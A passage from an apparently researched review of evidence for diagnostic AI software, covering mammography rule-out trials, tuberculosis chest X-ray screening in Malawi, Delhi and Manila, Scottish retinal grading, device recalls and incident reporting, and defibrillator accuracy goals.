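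The MASAI trial is strong evidence for using software to reduce the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports a 44% reduction in readings. But at least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial did not test an autonomous reader. The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

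The Spanish AITIC study tested rule-out reading. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, it included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. The Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the software strategy, examinations scoring 7 or less counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* lists the study as completed and sponsored by a biomedical research institute in Córdoba.

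The study was not randomised. Every examination went through both the software strategy and ordinary double reading, so each woman served as her own control. This allowed a precise comparison of the cancers each strategy found. It also protected the women, because two radiologists read even the examinations that the software had cleared.

The software strategy cleared 19,917 examinations, reducing the number of human readings from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 4.8%, or about 220 more women. This was a 15% relative increase, above the 5% limit the investigators had set.

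The gain in cancers detected came from the assistive part of the strategy, since leaving examinations unread can only miss cancers. Ordinary double reading found 24 cancers that the software strategy missed. The software had cleared 11 of these, and radiologists missed the other 13 even with its help. On the examinations that people read under both strategies, radiologists with software support found 54 extra cancers and missed 13, a net gain of 41. The 11 cancers missed by the autonomous part reduced the overall gain to 30.

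A programme could in principle keep the 41 and avoid losing the 11 if radiologists read everything with the software's help. This would take 39,834 more readings, about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. The calculation assumes that they would still have recognised these cancers after seeing a low score, but most were subtle. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, though fewer than half of the participants had it.

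AITIC can't show how many interval cancers the software strategy would cause, because radiologists also read the examinations the software cleared and could still find cancers it had missed. Measuring this would require a randomised trial in which no radiologist reads the cleared mammograms, and its investigators would have to accept that some women's diagnoses would be delayed.

### Tuberculosis in Malawi

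Two randomised trials in Malawi tested CAD for tuberculosis in places that depend on clinical staff with no radiology training. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) describe one of them, PROSPECT, in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*. The trial enrolled 1,462 adults at a primary care clinic in Blantyre that had nurses and clinical officers but no physicians. One group had usual care. A second was also offered an HIV test, and a third an HIV test and a chest X-ray. The CAD4TB software scored the X-rays, and people whose X-rays scored 45 or more were asked for sputum for an Xpert test.

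| By day 56 | Usual care | HIV test | HIV test and X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started tuberculosis treatment | 5 of 473 (1.1%) | 8 of 492 (1.6%) | 15 of 497 (3.0%) |
| Started it on the day of the visit | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Had confirmed tuberculosis that nobody had diagnosed or treated | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Died | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |

People in the third group started treatment at 2.9 times the rate of those in usual care (confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). Comparing the third group with the second is a fairer test of the software, because both were offered the HIV test. That ratio was 1.9 (confidence interval 0.8 to 4.5), so the difference could be due to chance. The investigators had planned for 17% of participants to start treatment, but so few did that the trial could detect only very large effects.

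The third row of the table is puzzling because the numbers are about the same in all three groups. If the software found cases that usual care missed, the investigators should have found more untreated cases in the other two groups when they tested participants at day 56. MacPherson and colleagues suggest chance, which is plausible with eight cases in total. The third group may also have had more tuberculosis to begin with.

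Even if the effect is real, the trial can't show how much of it came from the software's reading, because participants in the third group also had easier access to an X-ray and a laboratory test. The software sent 68% of those X-rayed for the laboratory test, so testing everyone directly might have found as many cases. The X-ray and HIV package cost about $20 more per person than usual care and was not cost-effective over the eight weeks of the trial, though benefits from earlier treatment might take longer to appear.

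The second trial, CASTLE, took place in a hospital where the death rate was much higher. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, randomised admission days for 415 adults with HIV. On some days patients had a software-scored X-ray and two urine tests for tuberculosis as well as usual care. Of these patients, 22.2% were treated for tuberculosis and 26.1% died within 56 days, compared with 11.5% and 25.0% under usual care. Burke and colleagues attribute most of the extra treatment to one of the urine tests. The trial shows that treating almost twice as many patients may not reduce deaths by enough for a trial of this size to detect.

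*Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which used the CAD4TB software to screen all 20,023 participants in Lesotho and South Africa. The trial compared the software alone with the software followed by a blood test for inflammation in people with middling scores. The software alone found 69 of the 73 cases identified by either approach, at $5,454 per case. Adding the blood test reduced the number found to 60 and raised the cost per case to $7,486. This comparison is useful to a programme that has already decided to buy the software, but it doesn't show how many of the 69 people would have been diagnosed without it.

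A trial now recruiting in Chinese primary care will compare AI-assisted reading with doctors' routine reading, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Screening for Improving Tuberculosis Diagnostic Yield*. AI Analytics' copy of the registry entry lists a planned enrolment of 22,000 people by the end of 2027. The result should be much more precise than PROSPECT's, but it will apply to clinics that already have someone to read the X-ray.

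### Are trials too slow?

Manufacturers can reasonably object that a trial's result may be out of date by the time it is published. PROSPECT used version 5 of CAD4TB and enrolled its first patient in November 2018. By the time the results came out in September 2021, version 7 was in use. MASAI's final results came out almost five years after the first woman joined.

The investigators spent about two of those years waiting for interval cancers to appear, which they could not speed up. Trials whose outcomes appear sooner can be much faster. The Bangladeshi trial took a little over four months, and ACCESS took about a year including follow-up.

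Many of the things a trial measures also depend little on the software's version. Young people in Baltimore completed the examination because the camera was in the clinic, and a better algorithm would not change that. Once a trial has shown that patients attend, staff act on the results and the laboratory can handle the workload, a test on stored images may be enough to support a new version, provided it flags a similar share of people. If it flags twice as many, the laboratory may no longer be able to handle the workload.

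A certifying body could therefore ask for a randomised trial of each way of using software, such as rule-out reading in breast screening, and for accuracy tests of each version, since requiring a new trial for every update would keep better software from patients. Without any trials, the body would have to assume that flagged patients get treatment and benefit from it, which CASTLE gives reason to doubt.

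### Is a control group unfair?

The other objection is that investigators should not withhold a reader from people who have none. This holds only if the reader is known to help them. Neither Malawian trial found fewer deaths, and in a population with little disease, false alarms can outweigh the benefit of the cases found. The objection is stronger where attendance is the main problem and good evidence already shows that software increases attendance. There, investigators could compare the software with remote reading, so that every participant gets a reading.

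Scarcity can also make a control group fair. If a health ministry has ten X-ray machines for 30 clinics, 20 clinics must wait with or without a trial, and drawing lots is as fair a way as any to choose them. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the clinics start without the software and adopt it in random order until all have it. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of this kind for software that assists physicians in reading chest X-rays.

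This design has two drawbacks. More clinics have the software late in the trial than early, so any other change over time can look like an effect of the software. MacPherson and colleagues think tuberculosis in Blantyre had fallen sharply by the time PROSPECT began. A similar fall during a stepped-wedge trial could make software appear to find fewer cases, unless the analysis corrected for it. The ministry also commits to installing the software everywhere before knowing whether it works.

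Randomising whole clinics or days, as in a cluster trial, avoids giving different care to people in the same waiting room. It also makes it less likely that staff will change how they treat the control group, which MacPherson and colleagues thought might have happened in PROSPECT. The cost is a larger trial, because patients from the same clinic or day tend to resemble one another. The number of patients must increase by a factor of

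1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than anyone else to 1 for identical. The Bangladeshi investigators assumed eight patients a day and a *ρ* of 0.15, which roughly doubles the number needed. With 200 patients per clinic, even a *ρ* of 0.01 triples it.

Investigators must also protect the patients who get the software, and doing so can make a trial less informative. In ACCESS, a retina specialist checked every image because IDx-DR is not authorised for people under 22. In PROSPECT, a radiologist read the X-rays remotely and the team recalled patients with abnormal findings. Clinics like the one in Blantyre do not normally have access to a radiologist, so the trial could not show what happens there when the software misses an illness and nobody checks.

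## Systems in use: programme data, field studies and incident reports

Programmes that routinely use diagnostic software tend to follow up only the people it flags, so they cannot count the cases it misses. Their results may therefore look much the same whether the software misses one case in ten or one in three.

### The people nobody tests

A tuberculosis programme in Delhi shows how large this gap can be. From July 2025 it held 3,566 screening camps in the city's slums. It used 21 handheld X-ray machines, according to The Union, an international lung-health organisation that helped to launch it. Software from Qure.ai, the company behind qXR, read the X-rays, and staff asked the people it flagged for sputum. The researchers published their results in the *Indian Journal of Tuberculosis* in August 2026. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) gives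 the figures for the nine months to March 2026:

| Stage | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X-rayed | 168,568 | – |
| Flagged | 18,377 | 10.9% of those X-rayed |
| Had a laboratory test | 16,866 | 91.7% of those flagged |
| Had confirmed tuberculosis | 877 | 5.2% of those tested |
| Cleared, with no laboratory test | 150,191 | 89.1% of those X-rayed |

Much of this is impressive. More than 90% of flagged people had the laboratory test, probably because staff collected the sputum at the camp. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in October 2026 that the equipment was out of action on only 3.5% of planned operating days. Some of the 877 would probably not have gone to a clinic for months, since more than 40% of the confirmed cases in India's national survey had none of the usual symptoms.

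The software's sensitivity is unknown, however, because no one knows how many of the 150,191 cleared people had tuberculosis. The next table shows four possibilities. It leaves out the 1,511 flagged people who had no laboratory test.

| Share of cleared people with tuberculosis | Cases missed | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 75 | 92% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 150 | 85% | 99.9% |
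| 0.3% | 451 | 66% | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 751 | 54% | 99.5% |

The programme's data fit all four rows equally well. They do determine the specificity, which is about 90% in every row, because nearly all the cleared people must have been healthy. A health ministry can therefore learn from such data how many unnecessary laboratory tests the software causes, but not how many ill people it sends home.

The 1,511 flagged people who did not have the test matter less. If tuberculosis was as common among them as among those who were tested, they included about 79 cases. Programme staff also know who they are and can look for them.

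A study in Cape Town suggests that the worse rows are possible. Janrode, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes*, asked every participant for sputum, whatever the X-ray showed. CAD4TB scored the X-rays of 537 people, 8 of whom had tuberculosis. At the manufacturer's threshold of 60, it flagged 15 people, including 3 of the 8. The other 5 made up about 1% of the people it cleared. Had the clinic tested only flagged patients, as in Delhi, it would have recorded 3 cases from 15 tests and had no sign that it had missed any.

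Eight cases are far too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity, and the confidence interval runs from 8.5% to 75.5%. The participants were also regular patients, so doctors had probably already found the more obvious tuberculosis cases among them, and 60 is a high threshold for this version of the software. Two physicians who read the X-rays did only a little better, finding 5 of 9 cases. Some of the people counted as missed may not have been ill, since the laboratory test can detect dead bacteria.

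The South African study of people living with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis has larger numbers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports that, at the recommended thresholds, products found 57–87% of all the tuberculosis present at the start. This range can't be applied to Delhi, because household contacts differ from slum residents and the products and thresholds differ too. But it is wide enough that a sensitivity of 85% can't safely be taken as the default there.

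The Delhi screening also missed any cases among people who did not attend, which even perfect software could not have detected. The people X-rayed amount to about 9% of the estimated 1.83 million residents of the slums covered, and 57% of those X-rayed were women. Amar Ujala reports that people without symptoms often saw no need for a test and that others were too busy working.

### Does a rise in cases help?

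Other programmes also lack laboratory results for people who screened negative. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* describes outreach to 9,585 people in Nigeria. Only those with presumptive tuberculosis went on to the laboratory test.

*Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* describes a programme in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, where qXR read 2,745 X-rays taken for any reason at three public health facilities. It flagged 363 patients, and doctors confirmed tuberculosis in 162 of them. Reported cases rose by 80% compared with the same months a year earlier, an increase that would be hard to attribute to chance. This comparison is closer to what a ministry needs to know than a count of confirmed cases alone, because it includes a baseline.

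The 80% rise could still have other causes. The facilities may have tested more people for reasons unrelated to the software, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule this out. Doctors also confirmed some cases on clinical grounds instead of in the laboratory. If they relied partly on the X-ray that the software had flagged, the confirmation was not independent. Even with the rise, the software could have missed many cases among the 2,382 patients it cleared.

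One remedy is to set the threshold so low that few cases can fall below it. A mobile health programme in rural South Africa did this with an older version of CAD4TB, using a threshold of 25. According to *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, the programme found 99 cases among 9,914 people. A radiologist who read the X-rays without knowing the results called 19 of the 99 normal. Of the people with tuberculosis, 79% had no symptoms and had the laboratory test only because of the software's score. A low threshold can evidently find disease in people an expert would have sent home, but it requires a laboratory that can handle the extra samples.

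### Manila: a threshold set by the laboratory

The Manila project had no such laboratory. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, screened up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could take only 30 samples from people the software flagged. The software could therefore flag at most 35% of them. Min reports the results at each operating point:

| Operating point | People screened | Flagged | Cases found | Share of tests positive | Cases per 100 screened |
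|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2 | 6% | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 | 15% | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 | 17% | 4.2 |

The first row covers only two weeks, so it means little. The higher threshold probably explains only a small part of the fall in yield from 4.9 to 4.2. Before raising the threshold to 32, the team checked the people it had already tested. Of the 473 who had scored between 28 and 31, only 7 had tuberculosis. The new threshold would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases, or 2%, which would lower the yield from 4.9 to 4.8. The rest of the fall must have had another cause, such as a change in who attended. Chance could be enough to explain it, though only just.

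This was a sensible way to choose a threshold, and much better than accepting the manufacturer's figure of 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases. But the team could count the seven missed cases only because it had been testing people who scored 28 to 31. After the change, these people were tested only if they reported symptoms, so nobody could repeat the check if the population or the X-ray equipment changed.

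The same limit applies to lower scores. Among the 53 people with scores from 24 to 27 who gave sputum, one (1.9%) had tuberculosis. That rate is no lower than the 1.5% in the score range above, but it is based on a single case. About 5,400 people scored below the threshold while it stood at 28. The software's sensitivity was about 83% if 1.5% of them had the disease, and about 96% if 0.3% did. Tuberculosis presumably becomes rarer as scores fall, so sensitivity was probably closer to 96%. Min's estimates of 96% and 97% for the two thresholds include only people who had a laboratory test.

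Manila's uncertainty is therefore smaller than Delhi's, mainly because the software flagged a much larger share of people. The comparison also shows why the share of tests that are positive is a poor measure of quality. A programme can raise that share by testing fewer people, and Manila's rose each time the threshold went up.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the software

German breast screening provides more complete data, because radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's software scored every examination, tagged the least suspicious ones as normal, and warned radiologists who had judged one of the most suspicious to be normal. Several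 of the paper's authors work for Vara.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The software's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the software group, or 0.8 per 1,000, which would account for most of the difference in detection.

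These figures depend heavily on adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tag in their list before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations with the software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had features that helped with difficult cases. The software group therefore had an easier mix, with 59% of its examinations tagged normal compared with 53% in the other group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to comparable examinations, matching on the group of radiologists and on whether the software had tagged the examination as normal.

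The correction goes in the right direction but may be incomplete. Among examinations not tagged normal, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the software group and 3.3% in the other group. If that imbalance persisted after the weighting, the software group had slightly more cancers to find, which would exaggerate the benefit. A check for leftover bias, which repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the software, found a difference of only 0.8%, though the confidence interval extended to 11.6%.

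Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancer was about 0.4 per 1,000, with a confidence interval that included zero. It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out whether the software prevented later cancers or added unnecessary treatment.

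PRAIM tested assistive software, so it provides no direct evidence about leaving mammograms unread. The Next Web makes this point about Vara, which cites the study as the foundation for its certificate to do so. However, Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 57% of examinations tagged normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher in the software group than in the other group, and recalls 15% lower.

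The calculation counts as missed only the cancers that radiologists found. They found 45 among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal. Of these, 20 were in the 154,891 examinations read with the software (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 were in the 107,164 read without it (2.3 per 10,000). The numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also reflect how radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, or they may have looked less carefully at images tagged normal. With the software, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning.

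If the higher rate is correct, radiologists using the software overlooked about 16 cancers that they would otherwise have found, far fewer than the 204 found after warnings. For rule-out reading, though, this means that 45 is a minimum, and that a study in which readers know the software's output is a poor way to count the cancers the software misses.

### Scotland: clearing images since 2012

Scotland's screening programme for diabetic eye disease introduced automated grading in 2012, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*. The software reads all the retinal photographs and clears about 40% of patients without a human reading. Those patients return for another test after one or two years, and people grade the other patients' photographs.

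*Design, recruitment, and baseline characteristics of the LENS trial* describes how eyes are photographed and graded. Staff take one photograph of each eye, using drops if the first attempt is inadequate. If the photographs are still inadequate, the patient is examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye. The software usually does the first level of grading, which separates images with any retinal disease from those without. Junior graders then look for disease that could threaten sight, and senior graders decide who needs a specialist.

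The Scottish arrangement is more cautious than the use of IDx-DR in American primary care. IDx-DR clears people with mild retinopathy, while the Scottish software is meant to flag anyone with any sign of retinopathy for further review. A patient with sight-threatening disease would normally have many small haemorrhages or bulging vessels, and the software would have to miss all of them to clear that patient. If a photograph is unreadable, the Scottish programme examines the patient itself instead of making a referral that the patient may ignore.

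The evidence from before the software was introduced was good. At the programme's request, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues ran it on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, 2013). People had already graded all the images at one of two regional centres, with clinical experts arbitrating, so the researchers could identify which patients the software would wrongly have cleared. According to a summary by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the software performed as well as it had in an earlier study.

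This comparison became harder once the software was in use, because nobody routinely grades the images it clears. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, describe the system as safe, cost-effective and robust. To develop a successor, they used national data from 179,944 patients between 2006 and 2016, but they had independent quality-assurance grades for only 744 images. For patients cleared after 2012, the routine grade may be the old software's own result. A new product trained on such grades or tested against them could repeat the old software's misses.

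Scotland has other ways to discover a miss. Patients return every one or two years, so a later photograph may show disease that the software overlooked. A national patient number also links screening results to general practice and hospital records, which would show whether a cleared patient later needed treatment. A serious, widespread fault would probably have been noticed in more than a decade of use. A moderate fault, such as missing 5% of early disease, might not have been noticed, because the missed cases would look like ordinary progression between visits.

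The benefit to the health service is easier to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*, a review of AI in diabetes, reports a reduction of more than 35% in human grading. It also notes that Scotland was the only part of the UK to use software in this way. The other UK services had the same evidence, so their doubts can't have been about workload alone.

Scotland's experience is good evidence for rule-out reading within an organised service that recalls its patients and employs trained graders. It is much weaker evidence for a clinic with no graders, where no one would be available to read the remaining 60% of images.

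### ChestLink and American retinal screening

There is much less public information about ChestLink, although it gained its European certificate in 2022. Oxipit planned to introduce it in three stages at each hospital. The software would first read old X-rays to estimate how many it could report alone. It would then write preliminary reports, monitored by hospital and company staff. In the third stage, it would issue final reports itself. The company expected the first unsupervised use in early 2023.

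The sequence is sensible because the first two stages provide a comparison that is unavailable in the third. But Oxipit's account omits the most important results, the number of X-rays ChestLink has cleared on its own and the share of those that turned out to be abnormal. The company bases its claims on supervised pilots, and supervision can change how carefully a hospital selects its X-rays and maintains its equipment.

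The available figures on retinal software in the United States mostly describe how much clinics use it. In *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023) followed four health centres that had installed LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR. Over a year, the centres' combined examinations rose from 89 to 174 a month, or about two per centre per working day by the end. All four authors work for the manufacturer, and four centres can't show how widely the system has spread.

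Growth was also uneven. Two centres began without a "clinical champion", a senior clinician who promotes the system among colleagues. After each appointed one, monthly examinations rose from 8 to 95 at the first and from 16 to 79 at the second. These peaks add up to 174, the total for all four centres at the end of the year, so either these two centres were doing fewer examinations by then or the other two were doing almost none.

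Even an accurate system adds little if staff rarely switch it on, though low use is not a safety problem in itself. Goldstein and colleagues report that staff booked follow-up appointments before flagged patients left, which should help, but they do not say how many patients attended or had the disease.

### Thailand: failures that staff could see

An early field study in Thailand remains the best-known account of problems with retinal software in ordinary clinics. Google researchers led by Emma Beede watched nurses use the company's software at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 and published their findings in 2020. The software had done very well on stored images. Nurses had previously sent photographs to an ophthalmologist and could wait weeks for an answer, so a result within minutes should have been a clear improvement.

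The software rejected about a fifth of the images as ungradable. Some clinics had no room that staff could darken, which made the photographs worse, and slow internet connections held up the queue. Patients without a result had to see a specialist elsewhere, often on another day. Some nurses could see that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they were frustrated at having to send the patient on a long journey.

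The share of images rejected depends heavily on the clinic, and Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%. If these were shares of patients, a clinic testing 1,000 people would have to refer 80 of them for poor images at the low end and 390 at the high end. The software flagged 29% of participants for disease in the IDx-DR trial, so a clinic at the high end could refer more people for poor images than for disease.

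Cameras and software have improved since then, and the later American trials had far fewer ungradable images. The study is still useful as an account of failures that were all obvious to the people in the room. The nurses knew when the software had refused an image, when the connection was down and when a patient faced a wasted trip, so they could complain and the researchers could respond. When the software wrongly clears a patient, the nurse sees a normal result and calls the next person, with no delay or complaint.

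### Recalls

Manufacturers and regulators correct faulty devices through recalls, which in the United States need not remove a product from use. A software recall there may mean only an update or a warning. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

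The early timing suggests that ordinary use quickly exposes faults that premarket testing missed. This is worrying for devices generally, but it also suggests that the system works when users notice problems. Most of the 950 devices assist an expert, and a radiologist who sees the software mark a rib as a tumour can report it the same day.

An autonomous reader may therefore have no recalls because it is reliable or because its errors go unnoticed. Recalls are also more likely for some faults than others. Staff in any clinic will notice a program that crashes, attaches a result to the wrong patient or stops working with a new camera. They will not notice sensitivity drifting from 87% to 75%, because the program still returns a plausible mix of flagged and cleared patients. In a clinic where 5% of people have the disease, that drop would mean 6 fewer people flagged per 1,000 tested.

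### Why few incident reports arrive

A missed case becomes an incident report only if a doctor later diagnoses the disease and learns that software had cleared the patient. The doctor must then obtain the original image and conclude that the disease was visible on it, and someone must make the effort to report the error.

Suppose doctors eventually diagnose half of all missed cases, learn of the earlier test in a fifth of those, and have the image re-examined in half of those, and that one in ten of the errors confirmed leads to a report. One missed case in 200 would then produce a report. These shares are invented, but none is unusually pessimistic for a clinic without specialists. In Delhi, 150 missed cases would produce about one report and 451 would produce about two, so incident reports could not distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 66%.

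Reporting rules can widen the gap in incident data. American hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but physicians' offices, where IDx-DR was designed to be used, are exempt. Manufacturers must report the events they learn about, but they depend on those offices to tell them.

Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff and patients in Manila for *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*. Staff had learned that the software gave high scores to older people with scarred lungs, mistook nipple shadows for disease and overlooked the swollen lymph nodes typical of tuberculosis in children, for whom it is not validated. They could recognise these errors because the team included radiologists and a tuberculosis doctor, whereas a technician working alone would have seen only its score.

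Even in Manila, the project's routine made missed cases harder to detect. Radiologists had read every X-ray before the software arrived, but afterwards they read only those above the threshold. They could still catch false alarms, but not cases the software had missed, because they no longer saw those images. Some staff wanted to be able to order a test for people below the threshold but could not, partly because the laboratory was short of capacity.

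Disagreements also disappeared from the project's records. One radiologist told Phillips and colleagues about having to complete a report for X-rays that the software had flagged but that looked normal. The radiologist sometimes ticked the software's suggested finding without believing it. Anyone who later compared the forms with the software's scores would wrongly count these cases as agreement.

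Patients are even less likely to report a miss. One woman in Manila was unsure what to trust when her X-ray result was negative and her sputum test positive, but she could compare the two only because the project had done both tests. Another participant believed that the computer could detect every disease. Someone who leaves with that belief has little reason to seek help for a cough, and no reason to suspect the software if the cough turns out to be tuberculosis.

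Most of the errors that come to light are false alarms. A flagged person has a laboratory test or sees a specialist, who finds nothing, and the programme pays for it. Staff see false alarms every week, while missed cases surface months later or somewhere else, if at all. A programme that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it. Manila's team guarded against this by checking its test results near the threshold before the second increase, but it had radiologists, a tuberculosis doctor and a research institute to call on. A clinic that relies on the software because it has no such staff will face the same pressure to raise the threshold and be less able to guard against it.

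## Earlier devices that replaced a diagnostic skill

Long before the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it had approved devices that do the work of someone trained to make a diagnosis. Automated external defibrillators interpret heart rhythms for bystanders who don't know how. In 1998 the agency allowed a machine to clear cervical smears without human review. People with no laboratory training also run simple tests in doctors' offices and at home. In each case regulators had to decide how accurate the substitute should be and who should try it out.

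### Accuracy goals for defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore a regular beat. Other rhythms, including a flat line, do not call for a shock. An automated defibrillator records the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest and identifies the rhythm. It then delivers a shock, tells the user to press a button to deliver one, or advises against it. One commenter told the FDA that this was sensing, not diagnosis. The agency disagreed in the Federal Register (2015) because the device interprets the recording.

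The American Heart Association published accuracy goals for automated external defibrillators in 1997. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for Cardiac Science's Powerheart range lists these goals alongside the devices' results in real rescues.

| Rhythm | Correct decision | Goal | Lower confidence limit | Recordings required | Result in rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | over 90% | over 87% | 200 | over 93% of 1,035 |
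| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | over 75% | over 67% | 50 | over 97% of 58 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | over 99% | over 97% | 100 | 100% of 428 |
| Flat line | No shock | over 95% | over 92% | 100 | over 99% of 1,969 |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | over 95% | over 88% | 30 | over 96% of 965 |

The goals include no minimum for fine fibrillation, in which the waves are very small. The Powerheart devices advised a shock for 56% of the fine fibrillation recordings.

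*Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* explains that automated external defibrillators have a higher accuracy goal for leaving a normal rhythm alone than for catching fibrillation because a wrong shock might cause cardiac arrest. Nishiyama, Nishiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Commercially Available Automated External Defibrillators*, add that a bystander who shocks someone without a dangerous rhythm could face legal problems. Implanted defibrillators, by contrast, should catch every dangerous rhythm, even if that means giving some needless shocks, which are less critical for the patient.

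Comparing each error with what would happen without the device supports the same order. A bystander without a defibrillator can't give a shock, so missing a shockable rhythm leaves the patient roughly where they would have been, while a wrong shock harms someone who would have been better off without the device. Most devices check again after two minutes, but the delay is still serious, since the FDA estimates that survival falls by 7–10% with every minute before the shock.

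High specificity also keeps most advised shocks correct. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010) uses a hospital study in which 23% of adults with apparent cardiac arrest had a rhythm that needed a shock. At that rate, 96% of the shocks advised by an AED with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct. If specificity were 95%, 84% would be correct.

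The association's method is worth copying for retinal and tuberculosis software, but its numbers are not, because a missed case is usually the worse error for such software. The association's goals apply to every manufacturer, vary with the harm each error causes, and come with a minimum number of cases. A retinal equivalent would set a stricter goal for sight-threatening disease than for moderate disease, whereas the targets in the retinal trials treated all disease worse than mild as a single group.

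Products held to the same goals are not necessarily interchangeable, however. Nishiyama and colleagues played the same 176 stored recordings to four defibrillators on the market. All four recognised ventricular fibrillation almost every time. For rapid ventricular tachycardia, one advised a shock in 36% of recordings and another, also made by Cardiac Science, in 96%. The Cardiac Science device also wrongly advised shocks for 26% of fast rhythms that start in the upper part of the heart. The company's results in rescues were better, but these recordings came from hospital investigations of people with rhythm disorders, and such rhythms are probably rare among people who have collapsed. A good average for "other rhythms" can hide a weakness in one of them, much as a good average specificity for tuberculosis software hid its poor results in people with scarred lungs.

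### Checking the stored recordings

Premarket tests of rhythm analysis use recordings that three experts have agreed on, without interference from chest compressions or movement, so performance in a real rescue could easily be worse. Defibrillators store the heart rhythm and their decision, so investigators can download both afterwards and check whether the decision was right.

*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) evaluated the devices' decisions during cardiac arrests in Boston from 1995 to 1997. A paramedic and a physician independently read 3,448 rhythms, and the medical director of the emergency service settled their disagreements. Sensitivity was 81.0% and specificity was 99.9%. Patients who needed a shock did not get one in 130 cases, and patients got an unnecessary shock in 2.

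The investigators also used the recordings to attribute 70 of the 130 missed shocks to the operator and 55 to the device. They could not classify the other 5. About 684 of the rhythms needed a shock, so sensitivity would have been about 92% if the device's errors had been the only ones. A regulator who looked only at the device would have thought it adequate, but the overall result alone might have led a regulator to blame the software for mistakes that better training could prevent.

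The reviewers also checked the rhythms that led to no shock, which is the most important part of the review for imaging software. If they had reviewed only the shocks, they would have found 2 of the 132 errors. Tuberculosis programmes that send only flagged people for a laboratory test likewise leave the software's negative results unchecked.

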